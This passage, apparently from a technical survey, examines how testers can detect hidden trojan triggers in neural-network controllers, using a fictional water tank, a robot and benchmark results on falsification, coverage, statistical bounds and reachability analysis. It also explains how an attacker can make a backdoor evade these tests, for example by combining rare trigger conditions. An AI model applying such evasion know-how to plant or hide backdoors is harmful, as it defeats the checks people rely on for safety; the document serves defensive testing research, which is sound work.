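If each independent random run has probability p of hitting the trigger, the chance of at least one hit in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance, n must be ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. If only a run's starting point counts, p is the trigger region's share of the tank's input space, 1/5,100, and n is about 15,300.

A run can also start elsewhere and pass through the trigger region on its way down. With r = 3.05 m, five bands of starting levels lead there:

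| Control steps before the trigger | Starting levels (m) | Width (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 to 5.10 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 5.49 to 5.61 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 6.10 to 6.25 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 6.86 to 7.05 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 7.81 to 8.05 | 0.244 |

Each normal step multiplies the distance to the setpoint by 0.8, so each band is 1.25 times as wide as the one below it. Together the bands cover 0.82 m of the 8.5 m range. The setpoint must also fall within a strip one-sixtieth as wide as its range, so p is (0.82/8.5) × (1/60), or about 1/620. About 1,900 runs are enough for a 95 percent chance of hitting the trigger at least once, provided each run lasts at least five control steps. The motion of the loop makes a run about eight times as likely to hit the trigger.

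An attacker can easily reverse that gain by adding conditions. Younesi and colleagues describe triggers that combine the robot's position, heading and destination. If headings are spread evenly, the robot faces within a particular 36-degree window 10 percent of the time. Each independent condition this restrictive divides p by ten. The last column of the table uses the competition's limit of 1,500 simulations.

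| Extra conditions | Runs for a 95% chance, starting point only | Runs for a 95% chance, passing through included | Chance of a hit in 1,500 runs, passing through included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,300 | 1,900 | 91% |
| 1 | 153,000 | 19,000 | 21% |
| 2 | 1.5 million | 190,000 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 15 million | 1.9 million | 0.24% |

At one second per simulation, 1.9 million runs take about three weeks and 15 million take about six months. The growth is exactly tenfold only if the conditions are independent. An attacker can make the growth more than tenfold by picking readings that rarely occur together, unless the tester samples each reading separately.

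### Gradients through the loop

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to a test would lower its robustness fastest. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, compute one for the whole closed loop:

1. Simulate a test. Find the critical time t*, at which the run comes closest to a violation, and the nearest violating point z*.
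2. Approximate the loop along the run by linear equations x′ = Ax + Bw, where w is the external input and the matrices A and B vary with time.
3. Start from the gap λ = x(t*) − z* and carry it backward in time with λ′ = −Aᵀλ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged.
4. Move the starting state in the direction −λ(0) and the input at each time in the direction −Bᵀλ. Keep both within their permitted ranges, and simulate again.

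Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested descent on the steam condenser with a recurrent network. Starting from three constant inputs, it reduced the robustness from about 0.2 to about 0.0003 but never below zero. They then combined it with a global search, starting a descent whenever the search stopped improving. Random sampling and simulated annealing alone each failed in all 50 runs of about 600 simulations. With descent added, both succeeded in all 50 runs, after an average of 87 and 62 simulations respectively.

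The method needs the linear approximations but not the network's weights. The modeling program Simulink can compute these approximations from a model's blocks or estimate them by perturbing the inputs. The method also assumes that the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted inputs, is smooth. The trojan network of Younesi and colleagues used ReLU, which has a kink at zero, so the method would not apply to that controller.

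Reducing the robustness led the search toward the violation on the condenser, but on the tank it leads the search away. For a run that starts at 5.15 m with r = 3.05 m, the critical time is the start of the run and the nearest violating level is 9 m. The gap is 5.15 − 9 = −3.85 m, so the method raises the starting level and does not change the setpoint.

Access to the weights would make the gradient exact but no more useful. Suppose the hidden rule changes the command by about 4.6 m at full strength, and this effect fades with distance d outside the trigger's edge as 1/(1 + e^(d/w)), with w = 1 cm. Ten centimetres outside the edge, the rule adds a slope of only about 0.02 to the command, compared with a normal slope of 0.2. At 20 cm, the added slope is about one millionth. With a ReLU gate, it can be exactly zero.

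Even the slope near the edge may not affect the robustness, because the robustness of an "always" requirement depends on the highest level in the run. Near the trigger, the highest level is the starting level until the hidden command becomes strong enough to push the tank above it. Gradients therefore help finish a search that has already reached the blurred edge of a trigger, but they do little to bring it there.

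### Searching for coverage

A search can ignore robustness and choose tests that reach states it has not yet visited. *Coverage Explorer* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) places a bell-shaped curve of fixed width on every state that a test has visited. It then takes the highest curve at each point of the space and uses the area under the result as the coverage score. In the paper's example, two states far apart score about 2. Adding a third state close to one of them raises the score only to about 2.6, because the curves of the two nearby states overlap.

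The tool fits a linear model to simulated runs, picks a target state in a thinly covered region and uses the model to plan inputs that lead there. It doesn't need the controller's weights, and flat robustness does not slow it down, but it is limited by resolution. A grid needs a test every 10 cm in both directions, or 5,100 tests, to be sure of hitting the tank's trigger from the starting point alone. That is a third of the number random sampling needs for a 95 percent chance of hitting it, but each extra condition still multiplies the number by ten.

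The tester also chooses which variables the coverage score includes. If it includes the tank's level but not its setpoint, 85 tests can cover the full range of levels at 10 cm resolution without any of them using a setpoint near 3.05 m.

Coverage measures differ in how well they expose such a gap. Corso and colleagues describe dispersion, the radius of the largest ball that contains no test. The tank's trigger region contains a circle of radius 5 cm, so a dispersion below 5 cm guarantees that at least one test lands in the region. They also describe star discrepancy, the largest mismatch between a region's share of the tests and its share of the volume. If no test lands in the trigger region, the mismatch there is only 0.0002. A set of tests can therefore miss the trigger region entirely and still score 99.9 percent on the coverage measure based on star discrepancy.

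#### Coverage inside the network

A tester who can read the network's internal activations can measure coverage by which neurons have responded. *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, 2023) describes FalsifAI, a tool with two nested loops. The outer loop keeps tests that produce new activation patterns over time, such as a neuron's output rising by more than a set amount within a short interval. The inner loop starts from those tests and searches nearby for lower robustness.

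FalsifAI clearly outperformed the standard tools Breach and S-TaLiRo on six test models. Its results were similar to or better than those of a method that spread its tests over the input space, so looking inside the network did not always help much.

Neuron coverage could still be particularly useful against triggers with several conditions, although this is an inference because Lyu's test models were not trojaned. Suppose one neuron in the trojaned tank's network responds only when the level is between 5.0 and 5.1 m, and another only when the setpoint is between 3.0 and 3.1 m. A random test activates the first about once in 85 runs and the second about once in 60. A search that keeps tests that activate either neuron can meet the conditions one at a time, and could combine them after a few hundred tests. A search that rewards only the final violation must meet both at once, which happens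 about once in 5,100 random tests. The advantage disappears if the attacker trains the network so that no neuron responds to a single condition.

A tester who has the weights can solve for an input instead of waiting for a search to find one. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes this approach, called concolic testing. It gives the example of DeepConcolic, which runs the network on one input, writes the conditions for activating an unused neuron as an optimization problem, and solves for a new input. Flat robustness doesn't affect this calculation. But the computation grows quickly with the size of the network, and it covers only the network, so the tester must still find out whether the closed loop can reach that input.

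### Rare-event methods and adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare failure by making failures more common in the simulations. If x has probability density p(x) in normal operation, the tester draws tests from another density q(x) and gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x). The average weight, counting safe runs as zero, estimates the failure probability in normal operation. A good q is hard to find without knowing where the failures are.

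Two common ways to find q are multilevel splitting and the cross-entropy method. Multilevel splitting keeps the runs with the lowest robustness, generates variations of them and repeats with a stricter threshold. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits q to the lowest-scoring runs. Corso and colleagues point out that both have the same weaknesses as the optimizers, because they search the same space in much the same way.

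On the tank, once the threshold falls below 0.85, every surviving safe run starts above 8.15 m, and no variation that stays there can reach the trigger. The estimated failure probability is then zero, although the true value is about 1/620 for uniformly random tests. A density that still samples the trigger occasionally is little better, because if it does so a hundred times less often than normal operation would, each hit is weighted a hundred times as much, but most estimates contain no hits.

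Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It penalizes a run that ends without a failure and also scores the run's disturbances by the logarithm of their probability. If the penalty is fixed, every safe run of the tank receives the same penalty, so only the probability scores can guide the search. Those scores favor ordinary inputs, but an attacker chooses a trigger because it rarely occurs in ordinary use.

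Neither approach needs the controller's weights. Both are well suited to failures that build up gradually, such as a tank that overflows after several unusually strong inflows in a row. A trigger with a sharp boundary has no such intermediate stages.

### Cheaper simulations

Since the number of runs is the obstacle, an obvious remedy is to reduce the computation each run needs. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) combines an accurate simulator with a less accurate one that needs a fifth of the computation. For each possible test on each simulator, the search estimates how much the run would reveal about the location of the minimum and divides that by the computation needed. It then runs the test and simulator with the highest ratio, without using the controller's weights.

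One version of the less accurate simulator added noise to the states, and the other rounded selected states to two decimal places. On three small control problems, combining the accurate simulator with the noisy version took 20 to 24 percent fewer accurate simulations than Bayesian optimization on the accurate simulator alone. Combining it with the rounded version took 10 to 20 percent fewer. Failures were common in these problems. On one of them, balancing a pole on a cart, random search reached an average minimum robustness of −0.098, close to the combined method's −0.102.

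The statistical model that guides the search assumes that nearby tests have similar robustness. After results of 4.05 at 4.95 m and 3.85 at 5.15 m, it would predict about 3.95 at 5.05 m, with little uncertainty unless it allows for sharp changes. The search would then be unlikely to test there. The faster simulator can also miss a trigger because it rounds to the nearest centimetre. The tank's trigger is 10 cm wide and survives the rounding, but one between 5.052 and 5.054 m would not.

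Replacing the network itself is riskier. In *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) note that neural controllers can take 4 to 50 times as long to run as linear ones. Their tool, Synthify, fits one or a few linear controllers to the network's behavior and searches for violations using those instead of the network. On eight systems, its success rate was on average 83.5 percent higher than PSY-TaLiRo's (also written Ψ-TaLiRo), and it found a single violation 12.8 times faster.

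Those systems had faults that a linear imitation could reproduce. For the tank, the best simple imitation is u = 0.2(r − x), which matches the trojaned controller on all but 1/5,100 of the input space. That formula is exactly the controller without the trojan, so a search on it will find nothing. This too is an inference, since Shi and colleagues did not test for triggers.

Simplifying the plant and keeping the original network is safer, as long as the simplified loop still passes through the trigger region. The time this saves is still small compared with the time that extra trigger conditions add to the search. For example, a simulator that runs five times faster does not make up for even one condition that holds 10 percent of the time.

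### Requirements on the command itself

A tester can also look for abrupt changes in the controller's commands, which usually occur when the trigger switches on, even if the plant stays safe. The trojaned robot's wheel commands, for example, changed suddenly as it entered the square around its charging station.

On the normal tank, each command is 0.8 times the previous one. The largest possible command is 1.6 m, when the tank is empty and the setpoint is 8 m, so the command never changes by more than 0.32 m between steps. A tester could therefore require every change to stay below 0.5 m. In the run that starts at 5.5 m with r = 3.05 m, the command jumps from −0.49 m to +4.2 m, far exceeding this limit.

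The jump limit also catches hidden commands that do not cause an overflow. A command of +2 m in the trigger region would break the limit but raise the level only to about 7 m, which the level requirement permits. If the trigger has blurred edges, the limit also gives the search a larger region to find, because a weaker hidden command is enough to break it. With the level at 5.05 m, the hidden rule needs about 95 percent of its full strength to push the level over 9 m, but only about 9 percent to break the jump limit after an ordinary step down from 5.55 m.

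For the robot, a limit on jumps in commanded speed reveals more than a limit on the speed itself. The robot's network imitates a conventional controller that sets forward speed in proportion to the distance ahead. At 14 cm from the charging point, a command ten times the normal one equals the controller's normal command at 140 cm, so only the sudden change is unusual. A jump limit must make an exception when the robot receives a new target, because the normal command can also jump then.

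This remedy requires a record of the commands but not access to the weights, and it does not fix the flat landscape. On the normal tank, the robustness of the jump limit is lowest with an empty tank and a setpoint of 8 m, again far from the trigger. The search must still hit the trigger region or its blurred edge by chance, but more of those hits will count as violations.

### Language models and arbitrary triggers

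LLM-Falsifier made the car exceed its speed limit much more easily when the prompt named the inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues inspected an open-weight model's reasoning on this task and found that it had negated the requirement, identified what would make a car go too fast, and chosen full throttle with no braking.

They did not test trojaned controllers, so any conclusion about triggers is an inference. For the tank, given the names "level" and "setpoint" and a limit of 9 m, the natural first test starts with the tank as full and the setpoint as high as possible. That test gives a robustness of 0.5 and starts in the part of the range from which no run reaches the trigger. Nothing about tanks makes a level of 5.05 m with a setpoint of 3.05 m more suspicious than any other pair. If the attacker chose the numbers arbitrarily, neither knowledge of the plant nor feedback from safe runs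 helps find them. The language model may still spread its tests well, but then it does no better than a coverage-driven search, and choosing each test takes more computation.

The argument is weaker when the attacker wants the trigger to occur at a useful moment, because a meaningful event is easier to guess than an arbitrary combination. The robot's trigger surrounds its charging station, and a language model given a list of destinations that includes "charging" might well propose a docking run among its first tests.

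## What can be claimed when no violation is found

Suppose a tester simulates a closed loop 1,500 times, the maximum allowed in the 2026 competition, and every run is safe. The loop may still be unsafe, but if the tester drew the runs at random, the number of runs gives an upper bound on how often a random run violates the requirement.

### The bound from independent random runs

Let p be the probability that a random run violates the requirement. By the formula for hitting a trigger, n independent runs are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were ln(1/δ)/n or higher, the chance of seeing n safe runs would be δ or lower. After n safe runs, the tester can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that

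p < ln(1/δ)/n

At 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. For the 1,500 safe runs, the bound is 0.2 percent, or one run in 500. A bound of one in a million requires about 3 million safe runs at 95 percent confidence and 6.9 million at 99.9 percent.

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses an exact bound that goes back to a 1942 theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks. If n random samples are all safe, at least a fraction q of the inputs is safe, with confidence 1 − qⁿ. The theorem requires no knowledge of the plant or the controller, and the bound does not depend on the state dimension, so the same number of safe runs gives the same bound for a robot with 28 state variables as for a tank with one.

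The 95 percent confidence level describes the test procedure, not the probability that a particular controller is safe. If p were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 testers would see only safe runs.

The fictional water tank with the hidden rule can pass this test. About one random run in 620 triggers the rule, a rate of 0.16 percent, which is below the bound of 0.2 percent. About 9 percent of testers who made 1,500 random runs would see no violation and would report a correct bound.

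Consecutive readings do not count as independent runs. The learned data-center controller took at least 24,000 sets of readings without a safety violation, but the temperatures in each set depended on those before it, so putting n = 24,000 into the formula would greatly overstate the evidence.

### The bound holds for one distribution

The probability p depends on how the tester draws the runs. The figure of one in 620 for the tank assumes that all starting levels and setpoints are equally likely. If the tester draws setpoints only between 4 and 8 m, because operators normally use those, p is zero and every run will be safe. The bound will be correct for those setpoints, but it does not apply to a run with a setpoint of 3.05 m.

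An attacker can choose some conditions instead of drawing them at random. If the attacker can set the tank's setpoint to 3.05 m but can't influence the starting level, the chance of a violation rises from one in 620 to about one in ten. If the attacker can also wait until the level is 5.05 m, the violation is certain.

If no situation is more than k times as likely in real use as in the tests, the violation probability in real use is at most k times the probability in the tests. With k = 10, a bound of 0.2 percent becomes 2 percent. No finite k covers an attacker who can steer the plant to a chosen state. The bound is therefore useful for accidental faults in ordinary operation, but gives little assurance against a trigger that someone intends to use.

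### Runs chosen by an optimizer do not count

*PART-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) points out that guided searches find violations faster because they sample selectively. For the same reason, a guided search that finds nothing doesn't support a conclusion about how safe the system is.

In the tank example, an optimizer that settles on starting levels above 8.13 m, which never lead to the trigger, can make 15,000 runs without finding a violation. Putting n = 15,000 into the formula gives a bound of 0.02 percent, about one-eighth of the true probability. The formula doesn't apply because the optimizer chose each run based on earlier results and concentrated the runs in a small part of the input space.

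A tester who wants both a search and a bound can reserve some of the budget for random runs and compute the bound from those alone. If 500 of the 1,500 runs are random and all 500 are safe, the bound is 0.6 percent. After finding a violation and retraining the controller, the tester needs new random runs, because the retraining may have fixed only the cases in the old ones.

### Part-X estimates the violating volume

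Part-X, one of the algorithms in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, tries to get a statistical conclusion out of a guided search. It estimates the violating volume, which is the share of the input space where robustness is negative. Its steps are:

1. Treat the whole input space as one undecided region.
2. In each undecided region, spread a first batch of tests evenly and choose a second batch by Bayesian optimization.
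3. Fit the statistical model from that optimization, a Gaussian process, to all the results in the region. At each point, it gives a prediction and a standard deviation s.
4. Over many points in the region, find the lowest value of the prediction minus 1.96s and the highest value of the prediction plus 1.96s.
5. If the lowest value is above zero, classify the region as satisfying the requirement. If the highest value is below zero, classify it as violating. Otherwise, cut the region in half along a randomly chosen input, unless it has reached the minimum size.
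6. Run some further tests in the classified regions, mainly where the model gives the highest probability of negative robustness. Reopen a region if the new results no longer support its classification.
7. Stop when every region is classified or the budget runs out. Compute the violating volume from the classifications and the fitted models.

Part-X fits a separate model to each region, so a jump in robustness in one region does not distort predictions in the others. It can also classify regions using another tool's tests instead of its own samples, so it can be used to compare different tools' coverage.

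#### Results on an F-16 model

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simplified F-16 model whose controller must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground for 15 s. The inputs were the initial roll, pitch and yaw angles. At each of several initial altitudes, they ran Part-X 50 times with up to 5,000 simulations per run, and compared the results with those from 250,000 uniformly random simulations.

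At 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated a violating volume of 0.0687 percent and random sampling estimated 0.0679 percent, but the Part-X interval was about one-eighth as wide. At 2,338.4 feet, Part-X found a violation in 4 of its 50 runs, while random sampling found none. Part-X did better at both altitudes, on a system where robustness changes gradually.

Neither random sampling nor Part-X found a violation at 2,350 feet. With 250,000 safe random runs, the simple upper bound on the probability of a violation is 0.0012 percent. Part-X gave an upper bound of 0.0000048 percent, which is 250 times lower. It used no more simulations than random sampling, so the tighter bound comes from assuming that robustness between the tested points follows the fitted model.

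#### What Part-X assumes

The error bounds for Part-X assume that robustness is bounded and smooth within each of a set of regions. They also assume that the Gaussian process's settings, including how quickly robustness can vary, are known, and that the first batch of tests in each region gives a model that passes cross-validation, a check of how well the model predicts results left out of the fit.

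A tank with a tiny discontinuous trigger can satisfy the smoothness assumption, because its robustness is smooth on either side of each jump. The assumption about the settings fails instead, because Part-X has to estimate how quickly robustness varies, and if all the tests miss the trigger, the estimate reflects only the tank's normal behavior.

With the settings from the 2026 competition, Part-X runs 20 evenly spread tests in the first region and 20 more chosen by optimization. Twenty random tests would have about a 3 percent chance of setting off the trigger, and the optimizer would again favor high starting levels. If all 40 tests miss the trigger, every robustness value is at least 0.5 and the values vary gradually. Part-X could then classify the whole input space as satisfying after a few cuts and stop, with an estimated violating volume of zero.

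The theoretical bound is weak when a region has only 40 tests. For n tests, the upper bound on the share of wrongly classified points is at least (ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1)/n at confidence 1 − α, which is 28 percent for 40 tests at 95 percent confidence. The theorem also assumes that tests are drawn at random, but Part-X chooses half of these 40 by optimization.

#### Results in the falsification competition

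Part-X was the only tool in the 2026 falsification competition with a probabilistic result. Its team carried the figures over from 2025 because the benchmarks had not changed. Each run could use up to 2,000 simulations. The table gives the results Khandait and colleagues report for the two neural controllers.

| Requirement | Input format | Part-X runs that found a violation | 95% interval for the violating volume |
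|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, NN | free | 10 of 10 | 48% to 88% |
| Magnet, NN | fixed | 10 of 10 | 0 to 13.6% |
| Magnet, NNx | fixed | 10 of 10 | 0 to 1.2% |
| Steam condenser | free | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 |
| Steam condenser | fixed | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.0027% |

The interval for the condenser in the free format excludes any measurable violating volume, yet FReaK found a violation there in all ten of its 2025 runs. On one requirement of a benchmark with a line of five cars, Part-X found no violation and reported an interval of 0 to 0, but ForeSee found violations in eight of ten runs. On another requirement, which sets a minimum gap between neighboring cars, Part-X reported 0 to 0 even though it found violations in nine of ten runs in the free format.

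The way the interval is computed may explain these contradictions. In the F-16 experiments, the interval came from the variation among the 50 repeated runs, so it measured how repeatable the estimate was. If the competition team did the same, ten runs that all estimate zero would produce an interval of 0 to 0, even if the fitted models in all ten shared the same error.

The first row of the table is doubtful for the opposite reason. If at least 48 percent of the input space led to violations, random testing would need about two simulations on average to find one. Part-X needed 15.2 on average, even though it spread its first 20 simulations evenly.

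The budget was also small for the number of inputs. Each undecided region needs at least 20 new simulations, so 2,000 simulations cover about 100 regions. The fixed format for the condenser has 20 inputs, and halving the range of each one once would create about a million regions.

### ε-ProVe lists boxes that are probably safe

ε-ProVe, the method of Marzari and colleagues, also divides an input space into regions, but it draws new random samples in each region and does not fit a model. It checks a property of the network alone, such as "with an obstacle ahead, never choose to drive forward". The plant and the control loop are not part of the calculation.

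ε-ProVe first adds an output to the network that is at least zero when the property holds and negative when it doesn't. It then takes a box of inputs, draws n random points in it, and records the lowest and highest values of that output. If the lowest value is at least zero, the box goes on the safe list. If the highest is negative, it goes on the unsafe list. Otherwise, the method cuts the box in half and tests each half with new points, down to a minimum size ε.

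The theorem that gives the 3/n bound applies to each box separately. For all m boxes on the safe list to be at least a fraction q safe, with total confidence α, the number of samples per box must satisfy

(1 − qⁿ)ᵐ ≥ α

Marzari and colleagues chose q = 99.5 percent and α = 99.9 percent. With these values, a single box needs about 1,380 samples and 10,000 boxes need about 3,250 each, so the number of samples per box grows slowly with the number of boxes. They used 3,500 samples per box.

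On two small networks with two inputs each, ε-ProVe took less than half a second to list safe boxes covering 78.5 and 43.7 percent of the input space. Exact counts put the safe share at 79.1 and 44.5 percent, but took more than three hours each. On a navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took 60.6 s to list boxes covering 64.7 percent, while a million random samples gave an estimate of 67.6 percent.

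The guarantee allows up to 0.5 percent of each listed box to be unsafe, which is more than enough to contain a trigger. Suppose the tank's safety property is that the next level, x + u, stays at or below 9 m. The hidden rule violates this property on one part in 5,100 of the input space, or 0.02 percent. The chance that 3,500 random points all miss this region is about 50 percent. If they all miss it, ε-ProVe would list the whole input space as one safe box, and its guarantee would still be correct.

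A tester can raise q above 99.98 percent to exclude a trigger of this size. This takes about 35,000 samples for one box at 99.9 percent confidence, which is quick for a network that computes a command in microseconds. The sampling argument also applies to complete runs of the loop, but each sample then requires a simulation.

### Conformal prediction applied to reachable sets

Conformal prediction puts an error margin on any model's predictions without assuming how the errors are distributed. The user collects K examples and computes a score for each, such as the size of the prediction error. If the next example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores. The user therefore sorts the K scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the margin. The next score stays within this margin with probability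 at least 1 − δ. For 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is the 96th smallest score.

*Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2026) uses this method to correct a reachable set. Like FReaK, it replaces the system with a linear Koopman model. One neural network converts the state into the model's variables, and a second converts them back. Computing a reachable set for the linear model is fast, but the set describes the model rather than the real system.

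To correct it, they simulate the real system and the model from the same starting states and record the error in each state variable at each time step. They divide each error by the largest one seen for that variable and time step in separate runs. The largest of these scaled errors is the score for the run. They then convert the conformal margin on this score back to the original units and widen the set by the resulting amount in each variable at each step. The widened sets contain the entire trajectory of a new run with probability at least 1 − δ.

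The largest test was a simulated swimming robot with 28 state variables, followed for 400 time steps. With 100 calibration runs and a coverage target of 95 percent, the sets contained 99.5 percent of new trajectories. The computation took 21.4 s, nearly all of it for the conformal step.

Nath and colleagues designed the controller in this test themselves, to make the swimmer follow a reference trajectory. A policy trained by reinforcement learning supplied only the references. The test therefore shows that the method works on a large loop, but it is not a test of a learned controller that might hide a trigger.

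The 95 percent coverage applies to references and starting states drawn the same way as those in the calibration runs. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration runs, the true coverage of a particular margin typically differs from 95 percent by about two percentage points.

If a trojaned loop misbehaved in one random run in 620, 100 calibration runs would have only a 15 percent chance of including at least one bad run. Even if they included one, the margin would probably not cover it, because the margin is based on the 96th smallest score and excludes the four largest. A 99 percent target requires using the largest of the 100 scores, and a 99.9 percent target requires at least 999 calibration runs.

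### Covering the probability or covering the set

An estimate of the reachable set can contain the outcomes of almost all runs and still be far from the true set. In one control step, the trojaned tank can reach levels from 0.4 to 8.4 m, as well as a separate band of unsafe levels from 9.2 to 9.3 m. If all starting levels and setpoints are equally likely, an estimate that contains only the lower range misses 0.02 percent of the runs, but a level of 9.3 m is 0.9 m above the top of that estimate.

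Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) study this difference in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*. They measure the error of an estimate by its Hausdorff distance from the true set, which is the largest distance from any point in either set to the other set. An estimate with a small Hausdorff distance cannot leave out a distant band, however improbable.

#### How many samples this takes

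Liu and colleagues consider a closed loop x′ = F(x) with d state variables and no external inputs. A tester draws independent starting states, simulates each for a time T, and estimates the reachable set at T from the endpoints. Three quantities determine how many samples are necessary:

- R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set.
- a is the required accuracy, as a Hausdorff distance.
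- L limits how fast nearby trajectories separate. Two states a distance z apart have rates of change that differ by at most Lz.

Two trajectories can move apart by a factor of up to e^(LT) by time T. A patch of radius a at the end can therefore come from a patch of radius only a·e^(−LT) at the start. This smaller patch occupies roughly (a·e^(−LT)/R)^d of the initial set, and the tester needs a sample in every such patch. The number of samples therefore grows as

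(e^(LT) R/a)^d

Liu and colleagues prove that this many samples, times a logarithmic factor and constants that depend on d, are enough for every reachable state to lie within distance a of the estimate. The proof assumes that the initial set has no thin spikes and that every part of it has some minimum chance of being sampled.

They also prove a limit that applies to every method of estimating the set from independent endpoints. With fewer than

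(e^(LT) R/a)^d · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2^(d+1)

samples, there is at least one system on which the method misses the required accuracy with probability greater than δ. The table evaluates this expression for R = 10a, LT = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| State variables | Samples needed in the worst case, at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 210 |
| 4 | 39,000 |
| 6 | 7.3 million |
| 8 | 1.3 billion |

Doubling the time horizon multiplies the last figure by about 3,000. By contrast, 3,000 safe random runs bound the violation probability at 0.1 percent, regardless of the number of dimensions or the horizon. These are worst-case figures, and far fewer samples can be enough if the plant's trajectories converge.

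A trigger pushes a control loop toward the worst case. If the hidden rule on the tank fades over about 1 cm, two levels on either side of the edge can end up more than 100 times as far apart after one control step. Without the rule, they move closer together. If the edge is perfectly sharp, there is no finite Lipschitz constant L, so the theorem gives no sample count.

#### Targeted sampling on a robot arm

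The lower limit applies only to independent samples, so Liu and colleagues also tested a targeted method, which uses the endpoints found so far to choose starting states likely to extend the estimate. They simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints, where each joint adds an angle and a velocity to the state. The table shows the factor by which the number of samples must grow to halve the error, calculated from their fitted slopes.

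| State variables | Random sampling | Targeted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 6 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times |

Targeted sampling helped more as the dimension grew, but the number of samples it needed still more than tripled between four and eight variables. Liu and colleagues conclude that it improves the constants and leaves the scaling unchanged. The benefit in their results is somewhat larger than that, because the error also fell at a faster rate over the range they tested. The arms had no hidden trigger, and a method that extends the edge of the known set has nothing to guide it to a band separate from that set.

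### Types of coverage

A statement such as "99.9 percent coverage" can refer to quite different quantities. The table compares what each type of coverage establishes and how a trigger can still go undetected.

| Type of coverage | What a good result establishes | How a trigger can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Few runs from the tested distribution violate the requirement | It is rarer than the bound, or an attacker activates it on purpose |
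| Volume | Most of the input space is safe | It fits within the share that the guarantee leaves open |
| Distance between tests, or dispersion | Every possible input is close to a tested one | It is narrower than the gaps between tests |
| Neuron activation | The tests produced many different patterns inside the network | It uses a combination of activations that no test produced |

Of the four, distance is the best suited to an attacker who can choose the state, because it does not depend on how likely each input is. But the number of tests in a grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The shop robot's controller has five inputs, so ruling out triggers that span a tenth of the range of every input takes 100,000 tests, even if every run that starts inside a trigger region shows the misbehavior. The data-center controller has about 80 inputs and would need about 10⁸⁰ tests.

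## Computing every state the loop can reach

A grid of 100,000 tests on the shop robot's controller still misses the states between the tests. Reachability analysis covers those states too, because it moves whole sets of states through the loop instead of one at a time.

Reachability is undecidable for nonlinear systems (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, *POLAR-Express*), so no algorithm can determine for every such loop whether it can reach a given state. The tools therefore compute over-approximations, and the difficulty is keeping these tight enough to avoid false alarms.

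### One control step

Most tools use the procedure that Wang and colleagues describe. Each control step begins with a set X that contains every state the loop can be in then.

1. Compute a set U that contains every command the network can give for a state in X.
2. Compute every state that the plant can pass through during the step, starting anywhere in X with any command in U. Compare these states with the unsafe set.
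3. Enclose the states at the end of the step in a new set X.
4. Repeat until the horizon.

The set of states the loop can reach during a step is called a flowpipe. It covers the whole time between two readings because a car could enter the unsafe set and leave it within one step. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) computes the flowpipe by adding the command to the state as an extra variable whose rate of change is zero. An ordinary reachability algorithm for nonlinear plants can then process state and command together.

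The fictional water tank needs no flowpipe, because its level changes once per step. Suppose the level x is between 4 and 6 m, the setpoint r is between 3 and 4 m, and the normal command is u = 0.2(r − x). The next level is x + u = 0.8x + 0.2r. Its lowest value is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8 and its highest is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6, so the exact reachable set is [3.8, 5.6].

A simple tool would use interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each quantity separately:

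- r − x is between 3 − 6 = −3 and 4 − 4 = 0.
- u is between −0.6 and 0.
- x + u is between 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 and 6 + 0 = 6.0.

The result, [3.4, 6.0], is 2.6 m wide instead of 1.8 m. Its lower end combines a level of 4 m with a command of −0.6 m, which the controller gives only at 6 m. This dependency error occurs because interval arithmetic treats x and u as independent, although u depends on x.

The hidden rule adds one more possible command, +4.2 m. An interval cannot have a gap, so U becomes [−0.6, 4.2] and the next level is in [3.4, 10.2], which overlaps the unsafe set above 9 m. The trojaned tank can reach 9.2 to 9.3 m from this box, but the overlap does not prove it, because a loose bound on a safe controller could also overlap the unsafe set.

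### Sets that keep track of dependencies

An interval box stores a lower and an upper limit for each variable. A zonotope stores a center and a list of directions, each multiplied by a factor that can take any value from −1 to 1. For the tank, with factors a and b, the starting box is

x = 5 + a, r = 3.5 + 0.5b

The normal command is then u = −0.3 − 0.2a + 0.1b, and the next level is

x + u = 4.7 + 0.8a + 0.1b

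This ranges from 3.8 to 5.6, which is exact. The level and the command share the factor a, so the −0.2a in the command cancels part of the a in the level.

Zonotopes are always convex and symmetric about their center, but neural networks and nonlinear plants often produce bent sets. Polynomial zonotopes can follow the bends because they also allow products and powers of the factors. Kochdumper and colleagues give a two-dimensional example whose points have the coordinates

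(4 + 2a + b + 2a³b + c, 4 + 2b + 2a³b)

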